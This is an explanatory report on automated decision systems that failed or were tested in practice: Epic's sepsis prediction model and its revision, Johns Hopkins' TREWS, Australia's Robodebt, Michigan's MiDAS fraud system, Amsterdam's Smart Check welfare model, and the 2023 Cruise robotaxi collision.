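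The high score in the top row includes predictions that the model made after the patient already had sepsis. The middle row closely matches the 2021 result. The bottom row covers the period when a warning would be most useful, and there the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its alerts were right about as often as random picks would have been, given that about 5% of all patients developed sepsis.

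Label leakage may explain only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions also have less information to work with. By the first sign of treatment, the typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders for tests and medicines, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 is a fair measure of the effect of predicting earlier, then only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall reflects its reliance on doctors' decisions. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that sepsis is hard to predict early, whether or not a model uses doctors' orders.

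The study covered a single medical centre, but evidence from elsewhere points the same way. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of zero minutes, so the typical alert gave no advance warning.

### Epic's reply

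Epic objected that the 2021 study had used too low a threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. That is true, but the model would also have missed more cases, and it already missed two-thirds of them. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended.

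The company also said that its customers could see the model's formula and inputs. This addresses the complaint that the model was a black box, but a hospital with that information still has to compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes.

Epic's best argument was that sepsis deaths fell. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company cited a study of about 11,500 patients in which sepsis mortality had fallen by 4%. Deaths matter more to a hospital than AUC, and an imperfect alert could still save lives by making staff pay more attention to sepsis. What appears to be the same study compared a period when the model ran silently with a later one when staff received its alerts. Something else could have improved between the two periods, and the study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. Faster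 antibiotics would be the most obvious way for the alerts to reduce deaths, but Kamran and colleagues cite other research that found no improvement in how quickly sepsis patients got antibiotics when a hospital used the model.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Epic also replaced the training target with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs.

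The best independent test so far is Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and both versions of the model scored the same patients as they came in. The new version did better at every site. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

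| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The most encouraging result is the small difference between the two AUC columns, which means the new version does not depend on doctors' suspicions the way the old one did. When it correctly flagged sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the site.

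The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, so Epic's original figures may have been realistic for some hospitals. The new model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, which both contributed patients from large referral hospitals that treat more complicated cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which had already found that the old model's accuracy varied by hospital. A validation result from one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will work at another.

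Emory could catch 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold score of 37, but Michigan had to lower it to 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the same software would have missed many more patients there.

Several features of the test favour the model. All four hospital systems had first tuned it to their own patients, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no complete blood count yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. This excluded patients whose sepsis nobody treated, whom a warning could help most.

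There is also disagreement about whether Sepsis-3 sets the onset of sepsis at the right time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians on when they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases. Their average answer was 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore predict sepsis several hours before the Sepsis-3 onset and still do so later than clinicians would have started treatment.

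Between 74% and 87% of the new version's alerts are still false alarms at the settings in the table. Each stay also counts as a success if the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, while a nurse has to decide whether to act on the score at a particular moment. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately in the 2026 study, they found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began in the next four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, similarly reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

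The 2026 study also checked accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It found no sign that the model was disproportionately worse for any group, but some groups were small. MetroHealth, for instance, had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. The study did not measure whether the new alerts reduced deaths. Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

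### A sepsis system with better evidence

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has stronger evidence of benefit. Its developers followed more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals and published the results in 2022. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients also got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

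A 3.3-percentage-point fall in mortality would save one life for every 30 patients whose alerts got a prompt response, a large effect for software. But all the patients in the study triggered alerts, and nobody randomly assigned which ones would get a prompt response. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if someone has recorded them. The study therefore shows that prompt responses to alerts are associated with better survival, but it doesn't show that installing TREWS saves lives.

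Randomized trials avoid this problem but are rarer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found that only three measured patient outcomes or treatment after a hospital introduced alerts. One was a randomized trial of a different system in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though it comes from a single hospital.

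The accuracy of TREWS does not obviously explain its better results. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that about 27% of TREWS alerts were right, close to the best figure for Epic's new version. It also lists a high false alarm rate and the need to calibrate the system for each site among its limits. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the system's success to its design, because nurses and intensive care doctors helped fit it into their daily work from the start. This is plausible, since an alert can't help a patient unless someone acts on it. But TREWS and Epic's model also differ in their training data, definitions of sepsis and hospital support, and no study has separated the effects of these differences.

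### How many hospitals check

Because of the variation between hospitals, each one needs to test a model on its own patients, but many do not. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports a survey of 2,425 US hospitals in which 61% of those with predictive models evaluated their accuracy locally and 44% tested them for bias. Well-resourced health systems tested more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. These less wealthy hospitals are therefore less likely to discover that a model is bad, and they have less money to recover if it is.

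Local testing is becoming more common. Among hospitals that had adopted machine learning, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives these shares:

| Local check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias in all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |

In 2024, 58.1% also monitored models after installing them, the only one of these checks that can detect a model getting worse as patients or treatments change.

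These figures probably overstate how well patients are protected. Hospitals report on themselves, and the national survey counts a model as locally evaluated if the test used data from the hospital "or health system", according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A small rural hospital could therefore count a test that used data mostly from patients at its parent system's main campus.

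A hospital can also test a model locally and still get the wrong answer. If Michigan's staff had evaluated Epic's original model on every score up to discharge, they would have found an AUC of 0.87, better than the company had claimed. They could then have truthfully told the survey that they had checked the model's accuracy, and kept using it even though its scores from before treatment began ranked patients no better than chance.

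## Automated welfare decisions in Australia, Michigan and Amsterdam

Australia and Michigan used software to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to, and later withdrew many of the accusations. Amsterdam built a fraud-detection model, tested it for bias, tried it on live applications and abandoned it when it did no better than the city's staff. Only Amsterdam's system involved machine learning, while the software in Australia and Michigan followed rules that officials had chosen.

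### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme that Australia's welfare agency, now Services Australia, ran from early 2015 to late 2019. The software compared the income people reported while on benefits with the tax office's annual income totals for them. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system".

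Australian welfare rules assess income each fortnight, while the tax office supplied one figure for the year. As BTW Media explains, an annual total could reveal a discrepancy worth checking, but dividing it by the number of fortnights could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Officials had used averages before Robodebt. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the main legal objection to the scheme was that it used the average as the only evidence of a person's fortnightly income.

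Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in total.

The size of her supposed debt depends on the benefit rules. Imagine a simple rule that pays A$600 a fortnight to someone with no income and takes away 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$200. If $B(y)$ is the payment due to someone who earns $y$ in a fortnight, then $B(0) = 600$ and $B(1000) = 600 - 0.5 \times 800 = 200$. Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt, in Australian dollars, of

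$$13 \times [B(0) - B(1000)] = 13 \times 400 = 5200$$

although she owes nothing.

Suppose a dishonest man with the same annual income earned A$2,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits, hid it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year. He was entitled to no benefits in those fortnights, so he owes A$7,800, but averaging would give him the same A$5,200 bill. The two people differ only in when they earned their money, which even better software could not have worked out from an annual total. The agency needed payslips or bank statements.

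Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but they seldom need benefits. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so a student who graduates in December and starts work in January spends half the tax year on benefits and half earning wages, much like the woman in the example.

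### The burden of proof

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later press statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counts more than 500,000 victims, which may include people whom the agency investigated without raising a debt.

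When the figures did not match, the agency wrote to the person and asked them to disprove the debt or pay it. Robodebt therefore shifted the burden of proof, which normally falls on the creditor, to the person accused of owing money. The woman in the example would have to find payslips from a job she had lost, perhaps at a company that had since closed. The letters also did not state the basis for the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so she might not learn that officials had averaged her income.

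The agency passed the work of checking each case to the people it accused. Some could do it easily, but those who had moved house, fallen ill or thrown away their papers were likely to end up paying whether they owed anything or not. LSJ quotes a warning that disadvantaged people will often be unable to disprove a government's claim, which makes their disadvantage worse.

Some people successfully challenged their debts, but each win cancelled only that person's debt, and the government kept using income averaging for others. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected the method in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

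### The legal warnings and the Royal Commission

Lawyers and officials had identified a legal problem before the scheme began. BTW Media reports that the government went ahead even though people working on the policy knew it needed a change in the law. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality", in a preface excerpted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

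The recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) suggest how the government could overlook legal advice. The report recommends that new policy proposals include any advice on whether they require legislation, and that the social services department finish draft legal advice within three months or record why it decided not to. Leaving advice in draft suits an official who would rather not have a firm answer. The report also recommends that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security rulings and that the department bring them to its head's attention.

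Holmes found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not followed the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). She called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The scheme had already ended by then. The Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging.

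The government had expected to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the cost at A$565 million. The harm went beyond money, and mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Commission.

Before sending the first letter, officials could have tested the method on a few hundred past recipients whose fortnightly earnings they already knew. They could have divided each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the results with the true figures. The errors would have been obvious, because the method fails for anyone whose income changes much during the year.

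### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, using rules supplied by the agency.

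Employers reported a worker's total wages for each quarter. If an employer did not break the total down by week, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who worked for five weeks and then claimed benefits would therefore appear to have earned wages throughout the quarter.

Fraud also requires intent under Michigan law, which wage records cannot show, so the agency inferred intent from a questionnaire. The court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the process. The agency asked claimants why they believed they had been entitled to benefits. It found fraud if they chose "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information intentionally. It also found fraud if they failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The agency reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped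 receiving benefits and might have moved or stopped checking their online accounts.

The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, or usually twice if the overpayment was under US$500. An alleged overpayment of US$1,000 became a bill for US$5,000, plus interest of 1% a month. If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, and that others have connected the growth to MiDAS.

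The best-known figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from an early review that covered less than half of the system's fraud findings. The state examined 22,427 findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports a fuller review of 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 70% of the findings and began refunding US$20.8 million.

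When the agency reversed a finding, it no longer alleged fraud, but the person had not always been entitled to the money. The agency maintained that in most of these cases people had received benefits they should not have had, without intending to deceive anyone. MiDAS had still been wrong to fine them for fraud. Averaging wages over a quarter caused many of the mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. The agency had averaged wages in 72% of them.

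In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of roughly US$6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had acknowledged wrongly accusing about 40,000 people. The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Michigan has since banned findings of fraud that rest solely on discrepancies a computer has identified.

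### Errors that claimants cannot escape

The fairness scholars' question of who bears the errors is especially pressing in welfare because claimants cannot switch agencies, whereas customers who dislike a bank's software can often switch banks. Claimants usually cannot ask the agency to decide their case without the software either, and complaining is risky when they depend on that agency for their next payment.

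Even a prompt appeal may not prevent harm. In December 2014 Michigan's agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed US$19,910. He protested on time and submitted information, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare its own findings "null and void" until September, and it later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which recounts his case, held that people in his position could sue the state for damages. Federal claims against the agency's supervisors failed in 2023 because the plaintiffs could not show that the procedures had broken any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

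When people have no good way to object, the agency is also less able to see its errors. Someone who pays a false debt because they cannot find their payslips looks the same in the accounts as someone who pays a real one. If officials judge the software by the number of successful appeals, it will seem most accurate among the people least able to appeal. This is a practical reason to treat an appeals process as one of a system's safety measures, as Raji and colleagues do. An agency can also use successful appeals to find and fix failing rules, provided that someone reads the appeals and can change the rules.

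The Robodebt Commission recommended that anyone subject to an automated decision have a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how the automation works and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. Finally, it said staff should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This last rule would matter most in a case like Bauserman's, because the state could not have taken his refund until someone had read his appeal.

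Services Australia reports that the government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. But the Commission had asked the government only to "consider" a common legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. In an opinion piece, The New Daily (2026) claims that neither exists yet, and that under some newer automated programmes a reviewer can only send a case back for the system to decide again. If so, a person who wins a review could receive another wrong decision from the same faulty rule.

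Better appeals may not fix the main problem. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of the harm. An appeal can correct a decision after the agency has made it, but it cannot make a government more willing to question whether its savings are real.

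### Amsterdam's model and its first tests

Amsterdam began designing a fraud-detection system called Smart Check in 2019, after several Dutch scandals. In the worst, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. The city let journalists examine several versions of Smart Check and the results of its trial. The Pulitzer Center published their joint investigation for Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

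When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. An investigation may delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors by having Smart Check, rather than a caseworker, choose whom to investigate. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

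Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a learned model that, roughly, scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see which ones raised an applicant's total. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, past benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for them. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An employee would check any application it flagged, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

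Past investigations are a risky source of training data. The city knows the outcome only for people its staff chose to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model can learn old biases from such records. If caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly associate that group with more fraud.

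The city also had to decide what fairness meant. It chose to aim for similar rates of wrongful investigation among applicants from different backgrounds. This is a reasonable aim, but it can conflict with other definitions, such as making flags equally reliable for each group. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in group A and 300 in group B have made serious errors. A model flags half of the applicants with errors and a tenth of those without. Innocent applicants in both groups face the same 10% risk. But the model makes 50 correct and 90 wrong flags in group A, compared with 150 correct and 70 wrong in group B, so a flag is wrong 64% of the time for group A and 32% of the time for group B.

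The data protection officer, an outside data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to it. In response, the city removed age and reduced the number of characteristics, but in March 2022 the Council still called for the experiment to end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

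The low rate of fraud creates the same difficulty as the low rate of sepsis in hospitals. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would correctly flag 18 applications and wrongly flag 97. Smart Check looked for all serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so its results could be better. But the calculation shows why the Council might object even to a fairly accurate model.

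### Reweighting and the live pilot

The first test, in May 2022, showed strong bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Its inputs did not include nationality or gender, so other characteristics must have carried some of the same information.

The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, so that some records counted more than others in training. Among applicants who had made meaningful errors, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. Suppose 60 people in one group made errors and 40 did in another group of the same size. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, both groups contribute 50. The model is then less likely to associate errors with traits that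 are common in the first group. The city had to use nationality to adjust the data, even though it kept nationality out of the model.

Reweighting appeared to work. The journalists confirmed that the new version was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was unconvinced. He pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that correcting this could still leave a problem for migrant women in particular postcodes.

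The city then ran a live pilot in 2023, in which Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed. This was a much better test than the earlier ones, because the applications were new and the model's results could be compared directly with the caseworkers'. The model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation.

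Bias also returned, in the opposite direction:

| Who chose the applications | Groups they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, in the city's analysis | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

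The journalists found that the model also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without. The city had not found this difference because its bias tests did not compare the two groups.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Distribution shift is one possible cause, because the model learned from people staff had already selected for investigation but then scored ordinary applicants. Reweighting may have overcorrected once the mix of people changed. Chance may also have contributed, since dividing 1,600 applications among groups leaves few wrongful flags in each to compare.

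The team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work.

The pilot exposed problems that every earlier check had missed, and the city stopped before the model took over from caseworkers. But the pilot involved real applicants, some of whom could have faced an investigation because of a model that was not ready. One council member asked whether the city would have done more good by spending the money on staff to meet the people it was trying to reach. The Participation Council had raised its objections more than a year before the pilot ended, and listening to them would have cost much less.

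### Whether caseworkers are any better

Some people who worked on automated welfare systems think Amsterdam compared its model with an imaginary fair official. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than humans. Two caseworkers may also judge the same application differently, or one may be harsher at the end of a long day.

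The Amsterdam figures support part of this objection. The city discovered that its caseworkers were biased only because it was building a model and wanted something to compare the model with. Van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said her group had always thought so.

The city could have defended an imperfect model if it had outperformed the caseworkers, but in the pilot Smart Check was no more accurate than they were, flagged more people, and was biased against the same two groups. Replacing the caseworkers with it would have led to more investigations without finding errors any more reliably.

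The published results do not show whether Smart Check was more consistent than caseworkers, because they do not include how often two caseworkers would disagree about the same application. Smart Check would presumably have given identical applications identical scores, but that would be an advantage only if the scores were good. Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, and a program that produces the same false accusation every time would score a perfect 1 on the outcome-consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

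Michigan provides some evidence in favour of human judgement. Reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, compared with 85% of those the computer had resolved. The computer sent investigators only some cases, however, and these may have been stronger. An error rate of 44% is also still very high. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions, judges reversed or changed the agency's decisions in 41% of the cases before them. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, but the figure suggests that the agency's problems did not all come from MiDAS.

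Human involvement can also make little difference. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings had potentially been fully automatic, but its own review attributed 64% of the unappealed findings to the computer. The two figures may rest on different definitions. An employee's involvement could amount to clicking a screen to record that a claimant had not replied, and staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees as the computer, so they would repeat its mistakes. Consultants had advised the agency to let the software recommend a decision and have an examiner review it, but they also proposed that a manager approve any decision that went against the recommendation, which would have made it harder for an examiner to disagree with the software than to agree.

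Software has the advantage that its owners can change it and test it again. Amsterdam cut the bias in its first model within months, at least on past records. Nobody made a comparable effort to correct the caseworkers, so the city's pilot compared staff working as usual with a model that experts had spent years improving. The two did about equally well. Training the staff, or having two of them review doubtful cases independently, might have produced a better result than either the model or the usual process. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

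De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could also be biased and might miss the people who most needed help. But anyone it picked wrongly would receive an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

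## Robotaxis in San Francisco

Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco show how a safety measure can cause harm. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut to wait for human help, and some got in the way of fire crews and an ambulance. Waymo's cars are nevertheless involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company and outside researchers.

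### The Cruise collision

Cruise commissioned two reports on the collision, a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

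| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Events on the road | Response of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the car's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time and accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her path and the Nissan's start to converge | Predicts both paths but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed at about 17.6 mph |
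| −2.0 | She is still close to the Nissan | Stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Begins to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
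| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs | Enters a degraded mode and slows down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest on her leg | Stays where it is |

The car's sensors detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, so the problem was mostly with prediction. A learned model correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman argues that accelerating because of a confident prediction is risky, since higher speed leaves less time to react to anything unexpected.

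The car still had room to stop. When the woman landed in its lane it was travelling at 18.4 mph, or about 27 feet per second. The deceleration needed to stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$ is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{27^2}{2 \times 21.5} \approx 17 \text{ ft/s}^2$$

which is about half the acceleration due to gravity. Cars can usually brake harder than that. Exponent calculated that immediate braking would have avoided her entirely, even allowing for the delay in the brakes, but the car took half a second to send the command. A human driver could not have reacted fast enough either. Fast reactions are supposed to be one of the main advantages of an automated car, however.

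### Why the car pulled over

The software classified the collision based on where the car had tracked nearby objects just before impact. At that moment, the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the software registered a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

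Engineers call this kind of manoeuvre a fallback. When a machine can't carry on normally, it moves to a state in which it should do no harm. For a bench saw, the safe state is to stop. The usual term for an automated car's safe state is a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane makes another vehicle less likely to hit the stopped car, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

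A camera on the car's left side showed the feet and lower legs of the woman trapped underneath throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear the scene, but the car was already moving. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Wheel slip then triggered a second fallback, which stopped a manoeuvre that might have continued for up to 100 feet.

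Koopman thinks the car should have waited for the assistants before moving. He suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, Cruise's attempt to reduce these frequent blockages made a rare accident much worse.

### What the reviews and regulators found

Exponent found no hardware or software in the Cruise car that failed to work as specified. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this situation, in which a hazard arises because a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the circumstances. Engineers call such an inadequacy a functional insufficiency.

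The technical findings are open to dispute. Axios reports Exponent's conclusion that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but Exponent's own timeline shows that this was true several seconds before the impact and that tracking became intermittent for the last two seconds. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent excuses the slow braking because a human could not have done better, and the failure to recognise the trapped woman because the software had no way to do so. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

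California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the collision. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time of these meetings. Cruise also left it out of two required reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA.

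On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still, for instance when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

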